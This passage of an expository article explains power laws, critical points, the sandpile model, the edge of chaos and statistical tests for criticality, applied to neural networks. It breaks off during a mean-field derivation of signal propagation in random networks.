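# Self-organised criticality and the edge of chaos as explanations for power laws in neural networks

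## Power laws, critical points and the two proposals

Researchers have used two ideas from the physics of complex systems, self-organised criticality and the edge of chaos, to explain why so many measurements on artificial neural networks follow power laws. In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed power. The error of a network falls roughly as a power of its size, and researchers have reported power laws in its trained weights, in the noise of its training and in the bursts of activity inside it. Physicists associate power laws with critical points, the exact settings at which a material passes continuously from one phase to another, so it is natural to ask whether networks are near a critical point too. According to the edge-of-chaos proposal, an engineer can put a network near one by choosing the spread of its random starting weights. According to the self-organised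 proposal, the network's own dynamics bring it to the critical point without anyone tuning it.

### Power laws and scale

Suppose that computer files of 2 kilobytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 kilobyte, and files of 4 kilobytes a quarter as common again. Each doubling of size divides the frequency by four, so the frequency varies as the size to the power −2. In general

$$p(x) = C x^{-\alpha},$$

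where the constant $\alpha$ is the exponent, here 2. Taking logarithms gives $\ln p = \ln C - \alpha \ln x$, which is a straight line of slope $-\alpha$ on log-log axes.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) uses the file example to show what it means to have no characteristic scale. Files of 2 megabytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 megabyte, just as files of 2 kilobytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 kilobyte. An exponential distribution, $p(x) \propto e^{-x/\xi}$, does have a characteristic scale, $\xi$. Doubling $x$ multiplies the frequency by $e^{-x/\xi}$, which is close to one when $x$ is far below $\xi$ and close to zero when $x$ is far above it. Human heights also have a characteristic scale. The tallest and shortest adult men on record differ by a factor of 4.8, while the populations of American towns and cities differ by a factor of at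 least 150,000.

Only power laws have this property, and the proof is short. Assume that rescaling $x$ by any factor $b$ changes the distribution only by an overall constant, $p(bx) = g(b)\,p(x)$. Setting $x = 1$ gives $g(b) = p(b)/p(1)$. Substitute that back, differentiate with respect to $b$ and set $b = 1$:

$$x\,\frac{dp}{dx} = \frac{p'(1)}{p(1)}\,p(x).$$

The solution is $p(x) = p(1)\,x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = -p'(1)/p(1)$.

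A power-law distribution with exponent $\alpha \le 3$ has no finite variance, and one with $\alpha \le 2$ has no finite mean, so its sample averages keep fluctuating however much data one collects. Power laws are one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in which large values are far more common than under an exponential or Gaussian. Distinguishing power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions requires statistical tests, because many curves look straight on log-log axes over a short range.

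### Why a critical point produces power laws

A magnet is the standard example. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat knocks it out of line. Below a critical temperature of about 770 °C, most atoms point the same way and the iron is magnetic. As the temperature rises, the magnetisation shrinks smoothly, reaching zero at the critical temperature. A phase transition is a change like this in the collective state of a system, and the quantity that causes it, here the temperature, is the control parameter. This transition is continuous because the magnetisation falls to zero without a jump, whereas boiling is discontinuous because the water's density changes abruptly.

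What happens to correlations explains the power laws. Well above the critical temperature, knowing the direction of one atom helps to predict only its near neighbours. The distance over which it helps is the correlation length $\xi$, and it grows without limit as the temperature $T$ approaches the critical value $T_c$:

$$\xi \propto |T - T_c|^{-\nu}.$$

The two-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a grid of arrows that point up or down, has $\nu = 1$ and $T_c = 2.269$ in units of the coupling between neighbours. Its correlation length is about 6 grid spacings at a temperature 10% above $T_c$ and about 57 at 1% above. Near the transition, the correlation between two arrows a distance $r$ apart falls off roughly as $r^{-1/4} e^{-r/\xi}$. Exactly at $T_c$, $\xi$ is infinite and the exponential factor equals one, which leaves a pure power law. Patches of aligned arrows then come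 in all sizes, and the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetisation responds to a weak outside field, diverges.

Real samples are finite, so $\xi$ cannot exceed their width and every power law is cut off at some scale. Finite-size scaling is the predicted shift in these cut-offs as the system grows.

Very different materials can also have the same critical exponents. A fluid at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable has the same exponents as a three-dimensional Ising magnet. As *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (Stephenson and Macomber, 2026) summarises the result, the exponents depend on the dimension and symmetry of the system and not on its microscopic details. This property is called universality, and systems that share their exponents form a universality class. Universality is why physicists think a crude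 model can predict some properties of complicated systems exactly, possibly including neural networks.

### The sandpile

Critical points are hard to use as a general explanation for power laws because someone has to hold the temperature at $T_c$. In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) wanted to explain power laws in varied systems that nobody tunes, such as electrical resistors, the flow of the Nile and the brightness of stars. They proposed that some systems reach a critical point by themselves, and gave a model that does.

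The model is a square grid with a whole number $z$ at each site, loosely the local slope of a pile of sand. The version spelled out a year later in *Self-organized criticality* (Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1988) starts with an empty grid and adds units one at a time at random sites. When $z$ exceeds a threshold, say 3, the site topples, losing four units while each of its four neighbours gains one. A neighbour that already held 3 now holds 4 and topples in turn. The next unit is added only when all toppling has stopped, so the driving is very slow compared with the relaxation. Toppling conserves the number of units except at the boundary, where they drop off the grid. An avalanche is all the toppling that one added unit sets off. Its size is the number of topplings, and its duration is the number of rounds of updating before toppling stops.

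The pile grows when the grid is nearly empty, because avalanches are tiny and almost no units reach the edge, and shrinks when the grid is overloaded, because huge avalanches carry units off the edge. It settles where, on average, one unit leaves for each unit added. A unit deep inside a grid $L$ sites wide moves at random from toppling to toppling and needs on the order of $L^2$ moves to leave. The average avalanche has to supply those moves, so its size must grow with the grid.

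That argument alone does not give a power law. Bak and colleagues found that in one dimension every slope ends up exactly at the threshold, and each added grain slides to the end of the pile and falls off. In two dimensions, a state with every site at the threshold is unstable, because a single toppling would destabilise several neighbours, each of which would destabilise several more, until the disturbance covered the grid. Such large disturbances leave some sites well below the threshold, and these sites help stop disturbances from spreading. According to Bak and colleagues, the pile comes to rest just when there are enough of these sites to stop a disturbance from spreading indefinitely. At that point, no characteristic length sets the size of an avalanche.

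The 1987 simulations were small, but they fit this picture. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with exponent 0.98 over about two orders of magnitude on a 50 × 50 grid, and the exponent was 1.35 on a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. The distribution began to depart from the power law at a size of around 200 on the 50 × 50 grid and around 70 on a 20 × 20 grid, as expected if only the size of the grid limits the avalanches. Bak and colleagues still found power laws when they removed up to a quarter of the links between neighbours, and whether they built the pile up unit by unit or let an oversteep one collapse. They had no theory for the value of the exponent, however. An exponent just below one also requires a cut-off, because otherwise the probabilities would not sum to a finite number.

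The phrase "without tuning" also needs qualifying. The threshold needs no tuning, since raising it just raises every $z$ by the same amount. But the model does depend on an external condition, that driving is much slower than relaxation. If units arrive so fast that avalanches overlap, the pile becomes steeper than critical and the power law is cut short. This condition is much looser than holding a temperature to within a fraction of a percent, and many natural systems meet it (mountains rise far more slowly than rocks fall). It is far from obvious whether anything in the training of a neural network meets it.

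### The edge of chaos

The other proposal started from a question about computation: which physical systems are able to store, transmit and modify information? Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, looked for an answer in cellular automata. These are rows or grids of cells, each in one of $K$ states, which all update together from a fixed table. The table gives a cell's next state for every possible pattern in its neighbourhood of $N$ cells, so it has $K^N$ entries. Langton picked one state as the "quiescent" state and defined a parameter $\lambda$ as the fraction of entries that lead to any other state. If $n$ entries lead to the quiescent state,

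$$\lambda = \frac{K^N - n}{K^N}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, all activity dies immediately. At $\lambda = 1 - 1/K$, every state is equally common in the table and the automaton produces nearly random noise.

Langton then turned $\lambda$ up by hand. A ring of 128 cells, with four states and five-cell neighbourhoods, took about 2 steps to settle into a fixed or repeating pattern at $\lambda = 0.05$, 60 at 0.40, nearly 1,000 at 0.45 and some 12,000 at 0.50. Above 0.50 the ring was effectively chaotic, and it reached its typical chaotic behaviour sooner as $\lambda$ rose, taking a single step at 0.75. Physical systems also take longer to settle near critical points. In a second set of runs, Langton started with a patch of 20 random cells on a quiet background. The patch shrank when $\lambda$ was below about 0.45 and spread when it was above. In neural networks, the edge of chaos is likewise the boundary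 between an ordered phase, in which nearby inputs converge, and a chaotic phase, in which they diverge.

The link to computation rests on an argument and some correlations. Computation requires local states to persist, for memory, and signals to travel, for communication. In the ordered phase, signals die out. Deep in the chaotic phase, each cell behaves almost independently of its neighbours and no signal survives the noise. Langton measured the statistical dependence between cells and found it was highest between the two phases, which led to the hypothesis that computation emerges most readily near the transition.

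The transition came at different values of $\lambda$ for different tables, and in many runs the disorder jumped abruptly instead of rising smoothly. Langton interpreted the jumps as signs of a discontinuous transition. Correlations do not normally grow without limit at that kind of transition, so one has to check that an edge of chaos is a critical point before expecting power laws there.

A cellular automaton also has no way to change its own rule table. The sandpile model includes a mechanism for reaching the critical point, but the edge-of-chaos proposal identifies a desirable state without specifying how a system reaches it. Natural selection was the suggested mechanism. Norman Packard, whom *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos: Again?* (2022) credits with coining the phrase "edge of chaos", tested this in the late 1980s with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps the best of a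 population of candidates and recombines and mutates them. His candidates were two-state automata with seven-cell neighbourhoods, which had to decide whether a row of cells started with more 1s or more 0s and finish all 1s or all 0s accordingly. After 100 generations, the rules clustered near $\lambda = 0.24$ and $0.83$, close to the two values where such automata, on average, pass between order and chaos.

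Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* and got a different result. Over 30 runs, with 100 rules in each population, the rules ended up near $\lambda = 0.43$ and $0.57$, and none lay in the regions where Packard's had gathered. Mitchell and colleagues also argued that good rules should lie near one half, because the task treats 0s and 1s alike and a rule whose table favours one of them will push some rows towards the wrong answer. A hand-designed rule from the 1970s with $\lambda$ exactly one half scored about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the best evolved rule. Populations drifted to one half even with selection switched off, because most possible tables have $\lambda$ near that value.

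I would not read this as a refutation of Langton, and neither experiment was a clean test.

 

Langton warned that $\lambda$ predicts behaviour poorly when tables are small, and he worked with tables of at least 1,024 entries, whereas the tables in the replication had 128. Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings and never found out why their results differed from his. The symmetry argument also applies only to this task. Even so, the replication removed the only experimental evidence linking the transition to success at an independently defined computation.

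The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects to the evolutionary story on other grounds in an online note, *The Edge of Chaos*. Selection favours organisms for acting in ways that help them survive and reproduce, not for transmitting information or being flexible. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, needs to digest lactose when there is nothing else to eat, whatever the information flow in its genes. The objection also applies to neural networks, because training selects only for low error and so can favour the edge of chaos only if being there lowers the error.

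### Neural networks and their power laws

A layered network turns a list of numbers into another list in stages. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry:

$$x^{l+1} = \phi(W^l x^l + b^l).$$

Before training, the engineer draws the weights and biases at random. Two settings fix their spread: the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$, divided by the width of the layer so that sums stay the same size in wide networks, and the bias variance $\sigma_b^2$. Training then adjusts all these numbers, written together as $\theta$, to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent does this by computing the direction in which the loss rises fastest and taking a small step the opposite way,

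$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

over and over, with a step size set by the learning rate $\eta$. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the computed gradient differs from the true one by a random error, the gradient noise.

The two variances are the obvious counterpart of Langton's $\lambda$, because an engineer sets them from outside and they determine whether a small difference between two inputs shrinks or grows from layer to layer. A counterpart of the sandpile is harder to find, since training would have to include a slow process that pushes the network towards instability and a fast one that relieves it.

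Four kinds of power law need explaining:

- Loss against scale. The loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the computation spent. With an exponent of 0.1, for instance, ten times the scale would cut the loss by about a fifth.
- Weight spectra. The weight spectrum is the distribution of eigenvalues of a weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose, and after training it can have a heavy tail.
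- Gradient noise. Very large errors in the gradient can be far more frequent than a Gaussian would allow.
- Avalanches. Bursts of activity inside a network can have sizes and durations that follow power laws, as neuroscientists have reported for brains.

The first is a relation between two measured quantities, like the inverse-square law of gravity, while the others are distributions. Newman's review omits relations of the first kind. Critical points produce both kinds. In the magnet, for example, the correlation length depends on temperature, and the patches have a distribution of sizes. But a theory that predicts the distribution of avalanches need not predict how loss depends on size.

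Power laws are also not enough to show that a system is at a critical point. Critical systems have them, up to a cut-off set by system size, but other systems can have them too. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) lists self-organised criticality as one of many mechanisms that produce power laws, alongside exponential growth observed at random times and optimisation under constraints, and suggests that they may be so common "because many roads lead to them". *Complex Systems* (2011) reports the prevailing opinion that there is probably no unified theory of power laws. Even for avalanches, which the critical account fits best, a power law is not sufficient evidence of criticality, according to *Self-Organization Toward Criticality by Synaptic Plasticity*, a 2021 review of brain models.

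A claim of criticality must therefore rest on its other predictions. The system should have a control parameter, and changing it should destroy the power law. Exponents for different quantities should obey fixed relations. The cut-offs should also change with system size in a definite way. Bak and colleagues checked this for the sandpile by rescaling the avalanche durations from grids 10 to 50 sites wide, and found that they all fell on a single curve.

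## How a power law is tested, and how one arises without a critical point

Those further predictions only matter if the data follow a power law to begin with, and a straight line on log-log axes is weak evidence of that. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of $x$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, is a good example of the problem. Its density satisfies

$$\ln p(x) = \text{constant} - \ln x - \frac{(\ln x - \mu)^2}{2s^2},$$

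which is a parabola on log-log axes. Its slope changes by only $2.3/s^2$ for every factor of ten in $x$. With $s = 2$ that is about 0.6, and sampling noise can hide so gentle a bend. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values from such a log-normal, 100 from an exponential and 100 from a power law with exponent 2.5, all above a minimum of 15. On log-log axes, all three samples looked roughly straight.

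Fitting a line to the plot can also give the wrong exponent. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with exponent 2.5 and fitted a least-squares line to the logarithm of the histogram. The fitted exponent was 1.39 with bins of equal width and 1.19 with bins that widened towards the tail. The standard errors were only 0.05 and 0.02, so the output gave no sign that the exponents were wrong.

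### Fitting and testing the distribution

Maximum likelihood needs no bins. It selects the exponent under which the observed values would have been most probable. Few quantities follow a power law at small values, so the fit starts at some minimum $x_{\min}$, above which the density is

$$p(x) = (\alpha - 1)\,x_{\min}^{\alpha - 1}\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

For $n$ independent values, the logarithm of the likelihood is $n \ln(\alpha - 1) - n \ln x_{\min} - \alpha \sum \ln(x_i/x_{\min})$. Setting its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

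$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})},$$

with a standard error of about $(\hat\alpha - 1)/\sqrt{n}$. If the average of $\ln(x_i/x_{\min})$ is two thirds, for example, the exponent is 2.5, give or take 0.15 with 100 values and 0.015 with 10,000. On the artificial data above, this formula gave 2.50.

Avalanche sizes are whole numbers, and the formula can be badly wrong for whole-number data. It gave an exponent of 4.46 for such data starting at 1, when the true exponent was 2.5. Replacing $x_{\min}$ with $x_{\min} - \tfrac12$ reduces the error to about 1% once $x_{\min}$ is 6 or more, but an exact version has to be solved numerically. The formula also assumes an exponent above one, so it would not work for the exponent of 0.98 that Bak and colleagues measured in their sandpile.

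Setting $x_{\min}$ too low includes values in the fit that do not follow the power law, and setting it too high discards values that do. Clauset and colleagues choose the $x_{\min}$ that minimises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted power law. In their trials, this worked well when about 1,000 or more values lay above $x_{\min}$.

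Researchers use the same distance to test the fit. They generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit a power law to each, and measure how far each set lies from its own best fit. The p-value is the fraction of these sets that lie further from their fits than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when the p-value is 0.1 or less. A high p-value does not confirm a power law, because small samples pass easily. Samples of 100 values drawn from log-normal and exponential distributions typically passed too.

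The remaining step is to compare the power law with other distributions. For each observed value, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two fitted distributions, then adds up these logarithms. A positive sum favours the distribution in the numerator and a negative sum favours the other, provided the sum is large compared with its expected random fluctuation. One important alternative is the truncated power law, $x^{-\alpha}e^{-\beta x}$. It includes the pure power law as the case $\beta = 0$, so it always fits at least as well, and the test has to allow for its extra parameter.

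Clauset and colleagues applied these tests to 24 data sets previously described as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, but a log-normal could be ruled out in only one of the 24. They found the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, and even there the comparison with a log-normal was inconclusive. For almost a dozen sets, including earthquakes and solar flares, a truncated power law fitted clearly better than a pure one. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) note in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that truncated power laws can also describe the weight spectra of neural networks more informatively. Truncation is not evidence against a critical point in a finite system, but the cause of the cut-off has to be checked.

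All of these tests assume that the values are independent. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) generated a random sequence whose values follow a power law with exponent 1.5 in the long run, but in which each value depends on the one before. With 100,000 values, the standard test rejected the true law almost every time. Values had to be 407 steps apart to be effectively independent, so the sequence was equivalent to only about 245 independent observations. When they shuffled the data and kept only that many values, the test rejected the power law 5% of the time, the expected rate at the 5% significance level they used. With the same correction, the test no longer rejected the standard law for earthquake magnitudes, but it still rejected a power law for the number of links per node in the Internet.

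This problem is probably common in neural networks, because gradients at successive training steps come from nearly the same weights and the eigenvalues of a single matrix are not independent. The procedure also applies only to distributions, so testing for a power law in loss against size requires comparing competing curves over as wide a range of sizes as possible.

### Stronger tests for a critical point

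Beyond the fit itself, the simplest evidence for a critical point is that the power law holds over a wide range of values. Over several factors of ten, the bend of a log-normal on a log-log plot becomes easy to see. But covering a wide range takes more data when the exponent is large. With an exponent of 1.5, about 3% of values exceed $1{,}000\,x_{\min}$, while with 2.5 only one in 32,000 does.

Relations between exponents are harder to satisfy by luck. Suppose that avalanche sizes follow a power law with exponent $\alpha_S$ and durations one with exponent $\alpha_T$, and that an avalanche of duration $T$ typically has size $T^{\gamma}$. An avalanche is then larger than $s$ when it lasts longer than $s^{1/\gamma}$, which has a probability proportional to $s^{-(\alpha_T - 1)/\gamma}$. The size distribution gives the same probability as $s^{-(\alpha_S - 1)}$, so

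$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha_T - 1}{\alpha_S - 1}.$$

In the simplest model of a critical avalanche, each active unit activates one other on average. The exponents are $\alpha_S = 3/2$ for avalanche size, $\alpha_T = 2$ for duration and $\gamma = 2$ for mean size as a function of duration. These satisfy the scaling relation $\gamma = (\alpha_T - 1)/(\alpha_S - 1)$, but its derivation requires only a tight link between size and duration, not a critical point. Measured exponents that satisfy the relation are therefore much more persuasive evidence of criticality if they also match those of a known universality class.

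Finite-size scaling tests the cut-off. At a critical point, the distribution of avalanche sizes in a system of width $L$ should have the form

$$p(s, L) = s^{-\alpha}\, F\!\left(s/L^{D}\right),$$

where $F$ is the same function for every $L$ and $D$ is another exponent. Plotting $s^{\alpha} p$ against $s/L^{D}$ should then put the curves for all widths on top of one another, which physicists call data collapse. If $D = 2$, doubling the width multiplies the cut-off by four. Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, applied finite-size scaling to bursts of activity in cortical networks. They found an exponent close to 1.5, and only the spatial extent of the system limited the largest burst.

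Varying the control parameter is a stronger test than observing a power law at a single setting. The susceptibility should peak at the critical value, and the power law should break down on both sides of it. The peak should also sharpen as the system grows. In the two-dimensional Ising model, doubling the width of the grid makes the peak about 3.4 times higher and half as wide. A mechanism unrelated to the transition would not be expected to produce a peak in the same place.

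Finally, a system known to have no critical point should fail the same tests. Touboul and Destexhe (2010), in *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?*, examined the sizes of negative peaks beyond a threshold in electrical recordings from the brain. The sizes came close to a power law, but the result changed with the threshold and failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Artificial surrogate signals also gave similar distributions.

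Random walks help to explain how a threshold can do this. Newman considers a walker that steps left or right with equal chance, and shows that the time it takes to return to its starting point has a distribution with a power-law tail of exponent 3/2. About 8% of walks take more than 100 steps to return, and 0.8% take more than 10,000. A steady drift back towards the start would cut the tail short, so a pure power law still requires the special case of no drift. But many slowly varying signals resemble a walk without drift over short times, and the time they spend above a threshold can then follow a power law over a limited range.

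*Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings* describes another control, using positive peaks in recordings from cat, monkey and human cortex. These peaks are less directly connected to the firing of neurons, but avalanches counted from them also appeared to follow a power law on log-log axes. Stricter statistical tests did not confirm the power law, and avalanches counted from the firing of individual neurons never clearly followed one. These results conflict with those of Klaus and colleagues, so it is worth running several tests on the same recordings.

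### Mixing exponentials and stopping growth at random

Two of the mechanisms that need no critical point take only a few lines to derive. The first is a mixture. Suppose that each value $x$ comes from an exponential distribution with rate $k$, so that it exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-kx}$, and that the rate varies from one value to the next. Give the rates the density $f(k) = k^{a-1}e^{-k}/\Gamma(a)$, where $\Gamma(a)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Averaging over the rates gives

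$$P(X > x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-kx} f(k)\,dk = (1 + x)^{-a}.$$

For large $x$ this is a power law, and the density has exponent $1 + a$. When $a = 1$, the average rate is one and the chance of exceeding 100 is 1 in 101. If every rate were fixed at one, the chance would be $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

Large values come almost entirely from the slowest rates. To exceed $x$ with reasonable probability, a value needs a rate below about $1/x$, and the fraction of rates that low is proportional to $x^{-a}$. The exact shape of $f$ does not matter, as long as it behaves like $k^{a-1}$ near zero. If there is a slowest rate, the power law ends at about one over that rate. For example, if rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, the density is

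$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-0.001x} - e^{-x}}{x \ln 1000},$$

which is close to $1/x$ from a few units up to a few hundred. Between $x = 10$ and $x = 100$ it falls by a factor of 10.9, compared with 10 for an exact $1/x$ law. This exponent is close to the 0.98 from the two-dimensional sandpile, so the value of an exponent alone may not identify its cause.

The second mechanism is growth that stops at random. Let something start at size 1 and grow exponentially at rate $g$, so that its size after time $t$ is $e^{gt}$. Let it stop at a constant rate $r$, so that it is still growing at time $t$ with probability $e^{-rt}$. To exceed $x$, it has to survive for a time $(\ln x)/g$. Therefore

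$$P(X > x) = e^{-r(\ln x)/g} = x^{-r/g},$$

and the density has exponent $1 + r/g$. Newman credits this version to Reed and Hughes, who suggested that variations on it could explain the sizes of cities, incomes and biological groups.

If the growth rate $g$ and the stopping rate $r$ are both 5% per step, one item in 1,000 grows to more than 1,000 times its starting size before stopping, which takes about 138 steps. Doubling the stopping rate reduces this fraction to one in a million, and halving the rate instead raises it to about 3%. Any positive $g$ and $r$ give a power law, so no tuning is needed. But the exponent changes continuously with the ratio of the two rates, whereas universality would keep it fixed at a critical point. Steady growth is also supercritical, so this power law can appear well away from any critical point.

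Growth need not be smooth either. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* describes Reed's more general mechanism, in which sizes grow by random proportions and the ages at which one observes them follow an exponential distribution. If the logarithm of the size drifts upwards at rate $g$ with Gaussian fluctuations of variance $v$ per unit time, the upper tail is $x^{-\zeta}$, where $\zeta$ is the positive solution of

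$$g\zeta + \tfrac{1}{2}v\zeta^2 = r.$$

With $g = r = 0.05$ and $v = 0.04$, $\zeta$ is about 0.77 instead of 1, so fluctuations make the tail heavier. Nor does the stopping time have to be exactly exponential. *On the Emergence of a Power Law* (2020), which applies the mechanism to COVID-19 cases in different counties, points out that only the tail of the stopping times has to decay exponentially. (Processes that keep multiplying by random factors without stopping can also have heavy tails, and they matter for gradient noise.)

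### A hidden variable shared by many units

Mixtures are especially relevant to networks because many units often respond to the same thing. The best-studied case is Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears half as often as the first, and the third appears a third as often as the first. In recordings from neurons, each item is a pattern of which cells fired and which stayed silent. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) argues that Zipf's law is, in a precise sense, a signature of criticality. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta showed in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013) that the law also appears in units that do not interact.

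A simple version of their argument has an exact solution. Take $N$ units, each active with the same probability $z$ and independent of the others once $z$ is fixed. Now let $z$ vary from one observation to the next, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A particular pattern with $K$ active units has probability

$$\int_0^1 z^K (1 - z)^{N-K}\,dz = \frac{1}{(N+1)\binom{N}{K}},$$

where $\binom{N}{K}$ is the number of patterns with $K$ active units. Each pattern is thus rare in exact proportion to how many others like it there are. For 100 units, the top of the ranking looks like this:

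| Units that differ from the majority | Rank of the last such pattern | Probability of each pattern | Rank × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 10,102 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0202 |
| 3 | 333,502 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0204 |

The probability falls by a factor of 1,600 while its product with the rank changes by 2%, so the probabilities follow Zipf's law. The full curve has steps because the patterns within each row are equally likely. If $z$ stayed at one half, every pattern would have the same probability and there would be no power law.

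Schwab and colleagues then gave the units different sensitivities to the hidden variable. In simulations of 200 such units, the slope of log probability against log rank was −1.012. Adding random interactions between units gave a slope of −1.011. They also analysed a single motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly, treating 40 successive one-millisecond windows as the units. The neuron's firing patterns came close to Zipf's law, and so did those of a simulated neuron driven by the same moving image. The simulation included only a changing stimulus and a short rest after each spike, so there was no network that could be at a critical point.

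This mechanism needs many units and a hidden variable that varies enough to change their behaviour substantially. In a simulation with 100 units, Schwab and colleagues got a nearly perfect Zipf's law when the standard deviation of the hidden variable was between 1 and 100, but not when it was 0.1.

*Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) explains why the variable has to be shared. Zipf's law requires $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability of a pattern, to spread over a range proportional to the number of units $N$. Independent units give a spread proportional only to $\sqrt{N}$, because their fluctuations mostly cancel. A shared variable gives a spread proportional to $N$ if it raises or lowers the unpredictability of most units together. Zipf's law also requires the distribution of $-\ln P$ to have no wide gaps,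 although it can be quite uneven.

This explanation is testable, because fixing the hidden variable should remove the power law. Aitchison and colleagues found that word frequencies follow Zipf's law overall, but not within most individual parts of speech, such as nouns. Differences between parts of speech accounted for 58% of the variance in $-\ln P$. In recordings from 30 cells in mouse retinas, Zipf's law also weakened or disappeared when they analysed each moment after a flash of light separately. The evidence was weaker for antibody sequences in zebrafish, where the proposed hidden variable was sequence length. Length explained less than half the variance in 12 of 14 data sets, and Zipf's law still held among sequences of the same length.

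Hidden variables also complicate the test of system size. Ngampruetikorn, Nemenman and Schwab (2023), in *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components*, calculated how much information one half of a system carries about the other. In an Ising model where every unit interacts with every other, this information grows without limit only at the critical temperature, where it increases as $\tfrac14 \log_2 N$ bits for $N$ units. In units that do not interact but share a fluctuating field, it grows as $\tfrac12 \log_2 N$ bits without any tuning. Growth with size is therefore not enough to establish a critical point, and one has to change the control parameter too. Even that can fail, because critical fluctuations that depend only very weakly on system size look the same as an outside influence. Ngampruetikorn and colleagues consider an outside influence the more likely explanation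 for most of the apparent criticality in biology. They call this a form of criticality too, but it involves no critical point in the sense used here.

Researchers have extended the hidden-variable idea to avalanches. In an artificial network, the input is an obvious shared variable, since every unit in a layer responds to the same image or sentence. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that a network can also inherit a power law from its data, because the covariances of large data sets often have power-law spectra. Unlike a neuroscientist, an engineer can hold the input fixed, replace the data or rebuild the network at another size.

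### A checklist for claims of criticality

1. Fit distributions by maximum likelihood, preferably with 1,000 or more effectively independent values in the tail. Report the p-value and the comparisons with log-normal and truncated forms.
2. Check that the power law covers several factors of ten and survives a change in the threshold that defines an event.
3. Measure more than one exponent. Compare them with the predicted relation and a known universality class, and see whether they drift when growth or stopping rates change.
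4. Repeat the measurement at several network sizes, and try to collapse the curves.
5. Move the control parameter, such as the weight variance, to both sides of the proposed critical point. The response should peak there, and more sharply in larger networks. If the claim is self-organised criticality, push the network away and see whether its own dynamics bring it back.
6. Hold the input or any other shared influence fixed, and see whether the power law remains.
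7. Run the same analysis on shuffled activity, on random signals with similar correlations and on a network known to be far from the transition. These should fail where the original network passes.

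## Signal propagation in random networks and the edge of chaos

Moving a control parameter across a critical point is a useful test only if one knows where the critical point should be. For layered networks with random weights, theorists can calculate this exactly in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The calculation gives the edge of chaos as a line in the plane of weight variance and bias variance, and predicts a power law on that line.

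### The size of a signal

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, began with one input passing through an untrained network. Let $z_i^l$ be the number that unit $i$ of layer $l$ receives before the nonlinear function $\phi$ acts on it:

$$z_i^{l+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}\,\phi(z_j^l) + b_i.$$

Each $z_i$ is a sum of many independent random terms. In a wide layer the values therefore follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and their mean square $q^l$, the signal size, is enough to describe them. The weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ and there are $N$ of them in each sum, so

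$$q^{l+1} = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi(\sqrt{q^l}\,\zeta)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $\zeta$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average.

The function $\phi = \tanh$ is S-shaped. It is close to $z$ for small $z$ and flattens out at −1 and 1. With no biases and a weight variance below one, the signal shrinks to zero. With a larger weight variance, or with any biases, it settles at a positive fixed point $q^*$, often within four layers. For example, $\sigma_w^2 = 1.76$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ give $q^* = 0.57$. At this value the average of $\tanh^2$ is 0.295, so the next layer's value is $1.76 \times 0.295 + 0.05$, which is again 0.57.

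Large and small inputs thus reach the same size after a few layers, so deeper layers can tell inputs apart only by how the inputs relate to each other.

### The factor χ₁

Now send two nearly identical inputs through the same network, and let their values at unit $j$ differ by a small amount $\delta_j$. The biases cancel, so the difference in the next layer is $\sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi'(z_j)\,\delta_j$. Squaring this and averaging over the weights shows that each layer multiplies the mean squared difference by

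$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,\zeta)^2\right].$$

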